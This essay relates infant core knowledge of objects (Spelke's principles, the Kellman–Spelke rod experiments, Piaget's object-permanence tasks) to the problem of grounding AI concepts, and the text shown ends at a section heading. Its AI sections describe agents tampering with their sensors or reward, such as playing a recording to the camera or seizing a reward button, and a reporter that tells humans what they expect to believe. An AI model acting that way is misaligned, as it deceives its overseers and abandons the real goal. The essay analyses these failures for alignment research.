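# Infant Core Knowledge of Objects as a Guide to Grounding AI Concepts in Real Things

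## Predicting sensations and referring to things

In their first months, human infants seem to expect objects to hold together, to move along connected paths and to go on existing when hidden. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke attributes these expectations to core knowledge, her term for a few early and automatic systems that represent objects, places, number, agents and so on. The expectations interest some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers because an AI system takes in numbers from its sensors, while its builders usually want it to deal with things beyond the sensors, such as animals, tools or people. A system that modelled the world with infant-like expectations might form concepts of those things more easily, and might be less likely to settle on concepts of patterns in its own sensor readings.

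Judging that suggestion requires a clear view of the difficulty, which comes in several versions that people often run together.

### A camera and three animals

A camera hangs on the wall of a room that holds a cat, a dog and a rabbit. Once a second it sends an AI agent a frame of 100 by 100 brightness values. Those 10,000 numbers are the agent's *sensory data*: what reaches it through its senses or sensors. It never receives a cat. (The forum writer Q Home starts from a similar room in *Half-baked idea*, a proposal about simple patterns of motion.)

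To predict the next frame, the agent needs a *world-model*, an internal model of what produces its sensory data, which it can also use to plan. Two very different world-models would work. One contains three animals, each with a position, speed, size and coat shade, and combines these with the lighting and camera angle to calculate what the frame should look like. The other contains only three patches of brightness on the sensor grid, with rules for how each patch moves and grows, and what happens when it meets the edge of the large motionless region that a person would call the sofa.

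The cat's position behind the sofa is a *latent variable*, a quantity in a world-model that the agent infers but never directly observes. The patch model also has latent variables, such as the rate at which a patch is drifting. The two models differ in their *ontology*, the kinds of thing a world-model represents as existing. The patch model's ontology consists of patches, while the other model's includes animals, light and a camera.

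Suppose each model gave a probability of 0.9 to each of the first 100 frames before it arrived. Each model has then given the whole record a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. By Bayes' rule, the record multiplies the odds between the two models by the ratio of these probabilities, which is 1, so the odds don't change. An agent that thought the animal model four times as likely at the outset still thinks so after 100 frames, and an agent that favoured the other model still favours it. In this case, which model an agent favours depends entirely on its *prior*, which is what a learner assumes or favours before it has seen any data.

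*Reference* is the relation between a concept and the thing in the world it is about, and *grounding* is whatever gives a concept its reference to things outside the system. Writing the label "cat" beside a variable does not ground it. Philosophers disagree about what would, and one candidate is causal contact between the thing and the concept. For now, we can ask the cruder question of whether the agent acts on the animals or on the images of them when the two don't match.

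### Actions that separate the animals from the frames

At frame 101 somebody opens the door. If it stays open, one animal will wander out by frame 200. The agent can shut the door, though the latch fails one time in ten. It can also cover the lens, or swing a small screen in front of the camera and play back the first 100 frames, which show all three animals. The agent's goal could be to maximize the number of animals in the room at frame 200, or the number of animal-shaped patches in the frame itself.

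| Action | Expected animals in the room | Expected animal shapes in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 |
| Shut the door | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Cover the lens | 2 | 0 |
| Cover the lens and shut the door | 2.9 | 0 |
| Play the recording | 2 | 3 |

Shutting the door gives an expected score of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 under either goal. While the agent can only shut the door or leave it open, both goals lead to the same choice, and an observer could not tell which one it had. Covering the lens would reduce the score to zero under the frame goal, but an agent with the animal goal would lose only its view. The recording is more worrying because playing it scores 3 under the frame goal. Since that is more than 2.9, an agent with this goal plays the recording and lets an animal walk out.

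Goals and world-models do not match one to one. An agent that has no variable for animals cannot have the animal goal, at least not in a form it can plan with. But an agent with an excellent model of animals can still have the frame goal, because its model also predicts frames. It even needs a good model of screens, doors and animals to think of the recording. Having animals in the ontology therefore seems necessary for caring about them, but is clearly not sufficient.

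Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend), describes the general problem. People train an agent through its observations, but they usually want a result in the environment. In the entry's example, a human presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on a plate. The agent might present an easily made fake apricot, take over the button, or alter the wiring between the button and its own input.

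The entry also gives a formal toy version, which applies to the room as follows. Let E₁ be 1 when all three animals are in the room and 0 otherwise. Let E₂ be 1 when the screen stands in front of the lens and 0 otherwise. The reward R is 1 when a person watching the video presses a button to mean "three animals". In the first phase, the designers restrict the agent's actions so that E₂ stays at 0, and R equals E₁. When they later lift the restriction, the agent can use the screen to get R = 1 while E₁ = 0, which is easier than keeping the animals in the room. Arbital predicts, without having run the experiment, that an agent trained by ordinary methods would first get its reward by keeping the animals in the room and then switch to using the screen.

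Two conditions rule out cheating. The agent must get better at achieving E₁ as its range of action grows, so a solver can't simply freeze its learning. The agent must also be able to reach every sensor, because otherwise it could appear to succeed by pursuing the reading of one it can't reach. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* sums this up by describing a demonstration that would count as progress, an algorithm that can spoof its own senses but still pursues the cause of the sense data.

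An agent could be trained not to tamper by using an extra signal that marks each fake success during training but is unavailable afterward. In a remark on the same entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is worth trying but doubts that it solves the underlying problem. The agent might learn only to avoid one kind of tampering that it does itself. If somebody else put the screen in front of the camera, Yudkowsky would expect an agent that had identified the animals as its target to do better.

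### The pointers problem

A goal defined over the animals instead of the frames still depends on a world-model, because the person who writes it down takes the animals from their own. The alignment researcher John Wentworth built the *pointers problem* on this observation. What people value is a function u(Λ_H), where Λ_H is the set of latent variables in *their* model of the world and u is how good they find a given state of those variables. The AI has its own latent variables, Λ_A. Even if the two models agree on the probability of every possible frame, the input to u may not appear anywhere in the AI's model. The problem is to specify which thing in the world, or which variable in the AI's world-model, the human goal is about.

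Suppose the owner of the cat wants it to be content. In the owner's model, contentment is a single hidden quantity that affects purring, appetite and posture. The AI's model might instead have hormone levels, muscle tension and feeding history, all linked, with no single quantity behind them. The owner doesn't want the AI to just make the cat look content, which is the recording trick again, or to adopt the owner's crude model and discard everything else it knows. A better standard is that the AI's estimate should track the truth about whether the cat is content, as the owner understands contentment. The owner already applies this standard to a vet, whose judgement of the cat they may trust above their own. A correlation between the AI's estimate and the owner's opinion is worth much less than one between the estimate and the cat's actual state, because the AI can bring about the former by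 misleading the owner.

Other difficulties often go by the same name. A goal that is only approximately right tends to produce bad results under strong optimisation (Goodhart's law), which is why the pointing has to be accurate. People cannot think through every consequence of what they value, and their behaviour fits many different accounts of their values, including some simple and badly wrong ones. An AI might also change what people want so that they are easier to satisfy. These difficulties would arise even if the AI divided up the world exactly as people do. The mismatch of ontologies is a further problem, and it is the one that infant expectations about objects have some bearing on.

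In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a partial result about when such mismatches are harmless. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two sets of observations but may use quite different latent variables. Suppose the two sets are an hour of frames from Monday and an hour from Friday. Each agent's latent variable must explain everything the two hours have in common, so that anyone who knows its value learns nothing more about Friday from watching Monday. Wentworth and Lorell call this condition mediation. Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one Bob uses, if and only if the value of hers can be worked out from either hour alone. They call this second condition redundancy, and a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent.

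This follows because Bob's variable must capture everything the two hours share. Redundancy means that each hour alone determines Alice's variable, so her variable is part of what they share, and Bob's variable determines it. The converse holds because the rules allow Bob to use either Monday's or Friday's raw frames as his latent variable. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each hour alone must determine it.

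Bob with raw frames as his latent variable closely resembles the patch model. Taken together, lasting facts about the room, such as how many animals it holds and how large and dark each one is, nearly meet both conditions, and the theorem holds approximately when the conditions do. In principle, one could therefore compute these facts even from a model that doesn't represent animals. But natural latents don't exist for every pair of observations. A more important problem for the camera is that redundancy makes a natural latent a function of the observations. If the observations are frames, a convincing recording played on a screen gives the same value as real animals would. The theorem guarantees translation between two models of the frames, but neither model distinguishes the screen from real animals.

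### When the agent's physics changes

So far the agent's ontology has stayed fixed. A capable agent will revise it, and a goal written in the old terms may then no longer refer to anything. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis and worked through a small example. An agent whose goal is to stand at the right end of a corridor believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five.

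de Blanc's remedy is to look for a map φ that assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one. The agent then scores a new state by translating it with φ and applying its old utility function. To choose φ, together with a second map going the other way, the method asks how well each model can stand in for the other. Translate a state, take a step, translate back, and see how far the resulting predictions stray from what the model would have predicted directly. A search from random starting points found several solutions. The best of ten runs matched the left end with the left end and the right end with the right end, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones. Under that map the agent goes to the right end, as anyone would hope.

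de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is not computationally practical for large models. The example is also kinder than it looks. The agent's sensors give a distinct signal at the right end of the corridor, so its goal was visible in its sensory data all along and the new ontology could hardly lose it. The animals in the room have no such signal to themselves.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers a harder case, an imagined agent meant to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems precise, since it only requires counting the carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmers may not know what carbon ultimately consists of, or they may know and still be unable to find the carbon inside the agent's world-model. The second problem is already severe for an agent that considers every computer program able to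 predict its webcam. The programmers know that a program's outputs are predicted webcam readings, but they have no general rule for finding diamonds in its inner workings.

Suppose the programmers allow only hypotheses in which the universe is made of classical atoms, as in the physics of about 1900, with carbon always coded as type 6. The agent can now count diamonds in any future it considers. Then it runs into quantum phenomena. A person would conclude that carbon atoms had always been made of nuclei and electrons, and would still want diamonds. The agent cannot consider that hypothesis. The simplest universe of classical atoms that fits the new data contains an enormous computer, itself built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. So the agent tries to make diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer. Arbital calls the person's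 way of keeping the goal while revising the physics *utility rebinding*, and reports no candidate formula for it.

Rebinding also involves decisions that physics does not settle. Once the agent knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but is heavier, counts as part of a diamond. According to the entry, problems are likely well before any revolution in physics, because even finding a more efficient way to represent diamonds changes where they are represented in the agent's model.

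A commenter on that entry objects that nobody would define a real goal by hand in a fixed theory of physics. An agent that had *learned* what "programmer" or "diamond" refers to could presumably apply the same learning again after a change of theory, and its beliefs about the referent would shift along with its beliefs about physics. On this view, the crisis arises only because the example is so simple that people are tempted to write the definition themselves. The objection seems right about the diamond case, but everything then depends on the agent having learned to refer to diamonds, and not to pictures of diamonds, in the first place. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem.

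### Asking the model what it knows

Perhaps the people in charge could leave the agent's goals alone and ask it questions instead. If the agent predicts that the frames will keep showing three animals *because* a screen will stand in front of the lens, then something in its model represents the screen. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) sought a training method that would make a model report such things. In their scenario, a vault full of sensors and actuators protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and executes the sequence whose predicted video looks best to a person. Some of those sequences swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

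They add a *reporter*, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People train it on cases simple enough for them to be sure of the answers. Two different reporters would pass that training. The *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. If the predictor keeps a record of what occupies each point in space, for example, the direct translator checks whether that record shows three animals in the room and answers accordingly. The *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions to compute what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

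If people have answered 1,000 training questions correctly, both reporters score 1,000. But when the agent plays the recording and the reporters are asked whether three animals are in the room, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes. Mistakes in the training answers push training towards the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter. If people got 5 of the 1,000 wrong, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and still scores 1,000, while the direct translator scores 995.

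Christiano and colleagues try several repairs and find a way for each to fail. One is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator needs a whole model of human belief, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's terms to human ones, so the penalty should favour the translator. But the model of human belief has a fixed size and the dictionary may grow with the predictor, so the penalty could favour the simulator once the predictor is large enough. Another repair is to have the vault's operator, who knows what happened, supply the answers. A reporter that makes the best possible inferences using human concepts would do as well on those questions as the translator, but would still miss any tampering that relies on physics no human understands. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, which also published *Eliciting latent knowledge*,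 adds that some later proposals cannot distinguish a direct translator from a disguised human simulator.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, so they have not shown that ordinary training *will* produce human simulators. More recent work addresses whether models have any knowledge to translate. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) collects evidence that language models often hold relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. For example, they can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and researchers have found, without using labels, directions in their internal activity that track truth. Extracting that knowledge is a separate problem. Some recent methods use a second language model to turn a model's internal activity into text, but Li, Ceballos Arroyo and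 colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, question whether the resulting descriptions reveal anything special about the model's inner workings. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors have used the mathematics of causal diagrams to restate the whole problem as training an agent to report its beliefs about variables that the questioner cannot see.

### Why better prediction does not settle it

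Strong models can have these troubles too. When an agent learns from labelled examples, better prediction leads it away from the concepts of animals, diamonds and honest answers that people meant to teach. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* follows the causal chain behind a training label. In the room, the chain runs from the cat to the light, the sensor, the picture, a person's judgement and finally a finger on a button. People mean to point at the cat, but the label records the button press. Suppose the person slips on a banana peel and presses the button when there is no cat. The concept "whatever gets the button pressed" can account for that label once it includes the peel, but the concept of cats cannot. So the better an agent understands the chain, the more its predictive accuracy improves by moving away from the cat. Experiments do not help either, because an agent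 that presses the button itself will confirm its hypothesis.

Without labels the pressure is weaker, but a model can still predict well for the wrong reasons. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its outputs. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The formulas they recovered were nonsense, one of them a cosine of a cosine of a mass, and each of five samples of solar systems gave a different one. Networks trained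 on the board game Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right one, which suggests they had recovered as much of the board as they needed for prediction.

A follow-up study, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It traced part of the failure to the way the network received its input. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started without any information about which bins were near each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate, and limited how far back the network could look. A network given a long history fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did, while one given only the most recent positions came to represent forces. These were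 simplified orbits around a fixed sun, and representing a force in a simulation is very different from referring to a cat in a room. Still, none of the three changes built in any information about gravity. General assumptions about smoothness and locality determined which of several accurate models the network learned.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate model of how its environment responds to its actions, and shows how to extract that model from the agent's behaviour. The error in the extracted model shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable and as its goals involve more steps. But the proof assumes that the agent observes the complete state of its environment. In the room, this would mean giving the agent the animals' positions, which assumes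 away the difficulty. If we treat the frames as the environment instead, the theorem guarantees only a good model of the frames.

So something besides predictive success has to favour animals over patches, and the prior is an obvious place to look. Infants seem to have a prior that works. An infant, too, starts from sensory data, such as patterns of light on two retinas, sound and touch, and nobody tells it which parts of the pattern belong to the cat. But it seems to pick out objects early and reliably, and it soon learns words for them. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from only a handful of examples, which is far too few to single out its meaning from all the patterns that would fit. Nearly all the work of finding things the word could refer to must therefore happen before the baby hears it.

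## What an object is for an infant

Adults can tell a cup from the table under it and the hand lifting it largely by colour and outline. Infants a few months old apparently rely on how surfaces are arranged in depth and how those surfaces move, and psychologists have tried to state the rules infants follow.

### The object principles

In *Principles of Object Perception*, Spelke (1990) framed the rules in terms of points on visible surfaces. Two neighbouring points in the field of view count as connected if they also lie next to each other in depth and stay neighbours when they move. *Cohesion* is the principle that two points belong to the same object only if a chain of connected points joins them. *Boundedness* adds the converse, that any two points joined by such a chain belong to the same object.

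*Continuity* and *solidity* then follow, with one extra assumption each. A point belongs to an object only through a chain of connected points, so it must exist for as long as the infant is watching. If infants also represent a lasting point as moving continuously, every part of an object must travel along a connected path. For solidity, two objects cannot share a point, because no boundary can separate a point from itself. If infants also represent at most one surface point at each location, two objects cannot occupy the same place at once, so one cannot pass through another.

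*Contact* is the principle that objects act on each other only when they touch. Spelke's 1990 version, "no action at a distance", is a rule for interpreting separated things as moving independently whenever the scene allows it.

| Principle | Event that obeys it | Event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | A cup slides along a table in one piece | The left half of the cup slides away and the right half stays |
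| Continuity | A ball rolls behind one screen, crosses the gap and rolls behind a second | The ball goes behind the first screen and comes out from the second without crossing the gap |
| Solidity | A ball rolls up to a wall and stops | The ball rolls through the wall and leaves no hole |
| Contact | A ball starts to roll when another ball hits it | The ball starts to roll while the other is still 10 cm away |

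Some everyday events violate these principles. A cracker that snaps in half violates cohesion, and a magnet that drags a nail across a table without touching it violates contact. Spelke also included a preference for seeing objects as rigid, but some objects change shape as they move, as a cat does when it stretches. She admitted that the account needed a fuller treatment of such motions.

The principles also leave a good deal undecided. They don't determine the boundary between a horse and its rider while the two move together. When two stationary things touch, three-month-olds seem to treat them as one unit, even if they differ in colour, texture and shape. By these principles, a cat asleep on a sofa is part of the sofa until it gets up. The principles do limit what could be an object. A horse's moving leg and the ground beneath it cannot form one, so the infant has fewer candidates to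 consider when later learning about horses.

Spelke and von Hofsten (1986) explained in *Do Infants Reach for Perceived Objects?* why these properties define an object and others, such as weight or a regular shape, do not. They asked which properties adults consider essential. An adult would still call something an object if it hung weightless in the air or had a lumpy, patchy surface, but would hesitate if it came in scattered pieces or jumped from place to place. They therefore said that infants perceive objects if and only if infants divide the world into units with the properties that adults consider essential. Young infants can meet this standard without understanding that an unsupported object will fall.

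### The rod and the block

Much of the case for these principles goes back to *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy* (Kellman and Spelke, 1983), a study of whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden thing as one thing. Gestalt psychologists had held that perception settles on the simplest, most regular arrangement, so two aligned sticks above and below a block should look like a single stick. Jean Piaget thought that infants see only the visible fragments until they learn to coordinate their actions on things. Kellman and Spelke instead favoured the view that infants start out with a notion of objects as connected things that move as units.

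In the first experiment, 32 infants aged about three and a half to four and a half months sat about a metre from a black rod whose middle was hidden behind a tan block. For 16 of them, the rod slid 15 cm from side to side, never far enough to reveal its middle. The experimenters repeated this display until the infant's looking time had fallen by half, which is called habituation. Then they removed the block and alternately showed a complete rod and two rod pieces with a 10 cm gap between them, both sliding as before. Infants who have lost interest in one display tend to look longer at one that seems different. An infant who had seen the hidden rod as connected should look longer at the two pieces, and an infant who had seen only fragments should look longer at the complete rod. The other 16 infants, a baseline group, first watched a display in which the top of the rod moved while the bottom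 stood still.

The table gives the main results from this and later experiments, all with groups of 16 infants. Each figure is the time an infant spent looking at a test object when it was first shown, minus the time spent looking on the last habituation trial.

| Display before the test | Connected object (seconds) | Object with a gap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Rod moves behind a still block | 0.6 | 32.2 |
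| Baseline: only the top of the rod moves | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Rod and block both still | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Triangle behind a block, both still | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Rod and block move together | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Block moves in front of a still rod | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Rod end and mismatched polygon move together | 5.4 | 19.6 |

After watching the moving rod, infants treated the complete rod as familiar and stared at the broken one. For half of the infants, the display had actually contained two separate pieces with a gap behind the block, so they seem to have perceived a connection that did not exist. The principles produce a guess about the hidden part of a scene, which can be wrong.

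With the rod at rest, the preference disappeared. Infants could tell the two test objects apart, because others who had first seen a complete rod in front of the block looked much longer at the broken one. They also noticed the parts of the rod that were visible around the block. In a further experiment, the gap between the test pieces was larger than the block, so parts the infants had seen were missing, and they looked longer at the pieces. Kellman and Spelke concluded that infants had no definite impression of how the still rod continued behind the block, much as adults have no definite impression of what is behind their heads.

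The experiment with the polygon separated motion from appearance. A black rod stuck out above the block, and an irregular red polygon with black speckles stuck out below it, out of line with the rod. When the two moved together, infants again looked longer at the version with a gap. Ten undergraduates who rated the same kinds of display also judged the rod and polygon to be connected, but less confidently than they did for a plain, stationary rod. Shape and colour strongly influenced the adults' judgments but had no detectable effect on the infants.

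The contact principle explains why motion should matter so much. If two separate things slide back and forth in perfect step, either one is acting on the other across empty space or the match is a coincidence. A hidden connection would explain the match. Two black sticks that line up need no such explanation, because the principles don't require an object to be straight or all one colour. The same reasoning may also explain why infants failed when the rod and block moved together. Perhaps the shared motion joined all the surfaces into one object, leaving no separate rod to complete.

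The study has some weaknesses. In the first experiment, the preference came mostly from the first pair of test trials and was gone by the second. The claim that appearance made no difference for moving objects is also less well supported than the claim that motion made a large one. Infants recovered 19.6 seconds of looking for the broken polygon display and 32.2 for the broken rod. With only 16 infants in each group, a statistical test could easily miss a moderate effect of shape.

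Later experiments narrowed down which kind of motion matters. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth*, found that up-and-down motion and motion towards and away from the infant worked as well as sideways motion. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) put infants in a moving chair. In one condition, the rod stood still while its image swept across the infants' field of view, and they showed no sign of seeing a connected rod. In the other, the rod moved along with the chair, which cancelled most of the shift in its image, and the infants showed signs of seeing a connected rod. Their grouping therefore depended on the rod's motion in the room, whereas a rule about patches of brightness, like those in the camera example, would predict the opposite results.

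An infant's concept of an object doesn't seem to depend on vision. Spelke describes experiments she ran with Arlette Streri in which four-month-olds held a ring in each hand under a cloth. If the rings moved rigidly together, infants later looked longer at a visual display of two separate rings. If the rings moved independently, they looked longer at a connected pair. They had never touched the space between the rings. A single system that takes input from both sight and touch is a simpler explanation than two separate systems that happen to follow the same rules.

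Infants infer fairly little about the hidden parts of an object, however. *Gestalt relations and object perception* reports that when the ends of a regular object moved together, infants expected them to be connected in some way but did not seem to expect a simple hidden shape over a more complicated one. Infants come to use colour and alignment later and bit by bit. Spelke reports that they began to see a partly hidden, stationary, uniformly coloured form as whole between five and seven months.

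### Core knowledge and its signature limits

*Précis of What Babies Know* (Spelke, 2024) treats the object principles as the content of one of six core knowledge systems. Each system has a limited domain and represents abstract properties that nobody can directly sense, such as the solidity of an object the person hasn't touched. It works automatically and unconsciously when a person attends to something in its domain. It is present from the start, guides learning, and stays the same throughout life, whatever the person comes to believe. It is also ancient, in that distantly related animals share it.

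Spelke predicts that any system with some of these features will probably have the rest, and offers an evolutionary argument. A system inherited from a remote ancestor has had to serve animals of many sizes in many habitats, which favours abstract content over content specific to one animal or habitat. Such general content is useful at every age, so the system is likely to persist throughout life. A system that works automatically is also safe from interference by brain systems that evolved later.

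Researchers recognise a core system by its *signature limits*, characteristic failures that appear in both infants and adults. These failures are better evidence of a shared system than successes are. A baby and a physicist could both predict where a ball will go by quite different means, but they would be less likely to make the same peculiar mistake that way.

One limit is that the system that keeps count of objects can ignore differences in appearance. Fei Xu and Susan Carey showed ten-month-olds a toy duck and a child's shoe that came out alternately from opposite sides of a screen, never both at once. When the screen was removed, the infants seemed no more surprised to find one object than two. Yet they had noticed the difference, because while the objects were alternating, they looked longer at a duck and a shoe than at two identical shoes. Another limit is that people can track only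 about three objects at once with this system, although an adult can consciously reason about a drawer containing twenty spoons.

### What the system leaves out

Sand and water lack cohesion because they have no lasting boundaries and their parts don't stay next to each other when poured. Infants who can keep track of objects have trouble with sand and water. *Perceptual (roots of) core knowledge* (Scholl, 2024) reviews evidence that this difficulty comes from the loss of cohesion and not from anything special about sand. When a single cracker breaks in two in front of infants, they lose track of how much cracker there is.

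Susan Hespos and Lance Rips found that infants distinguish non-solid substances from objects, and proposed a further core system for substances. In *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know* (2024), Spelke accepts this possibility but thinks that infants may equally have learned the difference. No one has tested whether infants expect the level of a liquid to rise when an object enters it. Solid objects displace water and do not strictly pass through it, so an infant who expected the rise would understand more than that water gives way.

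A shadow does not meet the solidity principle, because it occupies the same place as the floor and can cross and merge with another shadow. But it has an edge and moves as a whole against its background, so a system that relied heavily on motion might at first take it for an object. The principles exclude shadows by definition, but we can't infer from this how reliably an infant excludes them.

Infants can mistake an image for an object. Spelke and von Hofsten cite an experiment by Gordon and Yonas with a virtual object that infants could see in depth but not touch. The infants patted and pinched the air and closed their hands as if to grasp it. The object system can therefore respond to an image with the right depth, even though it can exclude real substances like water.

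### Knowledge, perception or something between

*Perception of Object Persistence* (Bremner, Slater and Johnson) describes the view that infants reason from innate core knowledge as a dominant account of what they know about objects. Researchers disagree about whether "reason" and "knowledge" are the right words. In 1988 Spelke thought they were, and held that infants work out where an object ends by thinking about it, much as adults work out what it would sell for. She has since abandoned this view, largely because research by Scholl and others showed that adults have the same object system as infants and use it unconsciously.

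Scholl draws the stronger conclusion that at least some core knowledge grows out of mid-level vision, and may be identical to it. Mid-level vision is the stage of visual processing that assembles edges and surfaces into objects and tracks them, before any deliberate judgement. Infants would then expect objects to persist because they *see* the world that way, without relying on a theory.

The argument rests on findings about infants that guided research on adult vision, and the reverse. Infants' trouble with sand led researchers to test adults, who also turned out to be bad at visually tracking things that pour. The finding that adults' visual records of an object suffer when it splits in two prompted the cracker experiment. Infants who watch an object go into a container remember its width, which determines whether it fits. Adults watching similar scenes are better at noticing changes that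 affect the fit, but they lose this advantage when the object merely passes behind something. If core knowledge and adult vision were unrelated, a failure in one would be unlikely to predict a failure in the other.

Scholl concedes that infants' core knowledge doesn't fully match mid-level vision. Infants seem to respond to one shape helping another up a hill, but nobody has shown that vision registers helping. The words people use can influence how infants track objects, whereas language has little effect on mid-level vision. Adults' vision also picks up things missing from most lists of core knowledge, such as the shape of an object under a cloth. In *Core Perception*, Bai and colleagues (2025) take the perceptual approach further and recast infants' early "reasoning" as sophisticated perceiving.

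In reply, Spelke places core knowledge between perception and thought, and says it differs from perception in three ways. Core knowledge keeps the same limits from infancy to adulthood, whereas perception improves with experience, as when a chess player comes to see threats on the board. Core knowledge is also wholly unconscious, unlike perception, which gives rise to conscious experience. Finally, perception and thought depend on the adaptable neocortex, while core knowledge probably depends on older brain structures beneath it. She adds that finding one's way to an unseen place, or remembering who is close to whom, can hardly count as seeing.

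That last point is persuasive for places and people but much less persuasive for objects, which most of Scholl's evidence concerns. The claim about the brain is still a conjecture, since Spelke knows of no study that has imaged these deeper structures while infants or chicks perform the relevant tasks. Scholl also answers an older argument, that core knowledge outlasts momentary perception, by pointing out that adults' visual records of objects survive interruptions of at least eight seconds. For objects, the perceptual account looks at least as strong as Spelke's.

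The philosopher Stephen Butterfill has a different complaint, that the core knowledge view explains and predicts too little. Suppose an infant stares at a ball that has apparently passed through a wall. Saying that the infant has core knowledge of solidity labels the result but doesn't predict whether the same infant would reach for the ball on the near side of the wall. Signature limits partly address this complaint because they predict where infants and adults should both fail, but they don't explain how the core knowledge system affects action.

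Liu and Xu (2024), in *Not all core knowledge systems are created equal*, cite experiments in which preschoolers and adults revised basic principles about objects and agents after a small amount of counterevidence. This appears to contradict Spelke's claim that core knowledge never changes. Spelke replies that the preschoolers answered verbal questions, so their explicit beliefs changed but the core system did not. She may be right, but if every change counts as a change of belief, no evidence could show that a core system had changed. A fairer test would give people the counterevidence and then measure their automatic tracking or looking.

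Other commentators on Spelke's book doubt that core knowledge is a distinct kind of thing. Infants hear a continuous range of speech sounds as separate categories, and they do this early, automatically and in common with other animals. If those features define core knowledge, the commentators argue, this ability should count as an example. Spelke answers that sorting into categories works across many domains and makes perception more efficient, whereas a core system contributes knowledge about one domain. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the definition depend on what counts as a domain rather than on the list of features, and the boundaries of domains are disputed.

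### Whether this amounts to a concept

In 1988, Spelke held that a four-month-old who perceives a partly hidden rod as one object has a concept of an object in the ordinary sense and uses it to think. She now holds that the infant has an abstract concept that guides expectation and learning but is unavailable to conscious thought. On this view, the infant can apply the concept to the rod in front of it but cannot wonder whether a shadow is an object.

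If Scholl is right, an infant may not need a general concept of solid, lasting units to see a cup as one, just as an adult can see depth in a picture while knowing that it is flat. Concepts formed later could still draw on these percepts. Butterfill's complaint implies that the term "core knowledge" does not settle the matter until somebody specifies what the state does in reasoning and action. Those who see no boundary around core knowledge can replace the question with smaller ones about particular abilities, such as whether an infant can keep track of a cup, recognise it tomorrow, or treat it as the same sort of thing as another cup.

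## Object permanence and how it is tested in infants

*Object permanence* is the ability to represent an object as still existing while one cannot sense it. It bears on reference because a cup hidden under a cloth contributes nothing to an infant's current sensory data, so an infant who still represents the cup must be using something like a latent variable. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget watched infants search for hidden toys and concluded that this ability begins at about nine months. Studies of how long infants look at things suggest that it begins by four or five months, and psychologists still disagree about why the two kinds of test give different ages.

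### Piaget's search tasks

In Piaget's basic test, an infant watches an adult cover an attractive toy with a cloth. Infants younger than about nine months don't try to lift the cloth, although they can grasp cloths and toys. Piaget inferred that the toy had stopped existing for them, that it was "a mere image which reenters the void as soon as it vanishes".

Piaget knew of behaviour that seemed to show object permanence in younger infants. Infants less than a month old may look away from an object and look back at it seconds later. Between four and nine months, infants who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path, and they stretch out an arm after a toy they have dropped. Piaget thought they were only continuing or repeating an action that had worked before. If it failed, they didn't try another. A nine-month-old whose ball has rolled behind a cushion will lift the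 cushion, pull it aside or grope behind it. To Piaget, this flexibility showed that the infant now thought of the ball as an object in a particular place.

An experimenter hides a toy under box A several times, and the infant finds it there each time. The experimenter then hides it under box B, in full view and just as close. Infants of ten months or younger typically still search under A, a mistake called the *A-not-B error*. By twelve months they typically search under B. Piaget took the error to mean that infants still connected the toy's existence with the action that had recovered it. In his scheme, infants learn between about 12 and 18 months to follow a toy through several visible hidings. They can follow moves they haven't seen only after that, as when somebody hides a toy in a matchbox, puts the box under a pillow, secretly tips the toy out and hands back the empty box.

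Other researchers have confirmed most of these observations, but many reject Piaget's explanation. An infant who leaves the cloth alone may have forgotten the toy, or may be unable to plan a search. In the 1960s and 1970s, T. G. R. Bower tried to avoid this problem by testing whether infants' eyes anticipated the return of an object hidden behind a screen. Some of his results failed to replicate. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, added that Piaget could have explained most of his other results as continued actions, since an infant already tracking an object may keep moving its eyes after the object disappears. They wanted a test that didn't require infants to search or track.

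### The violation-of-expectation method

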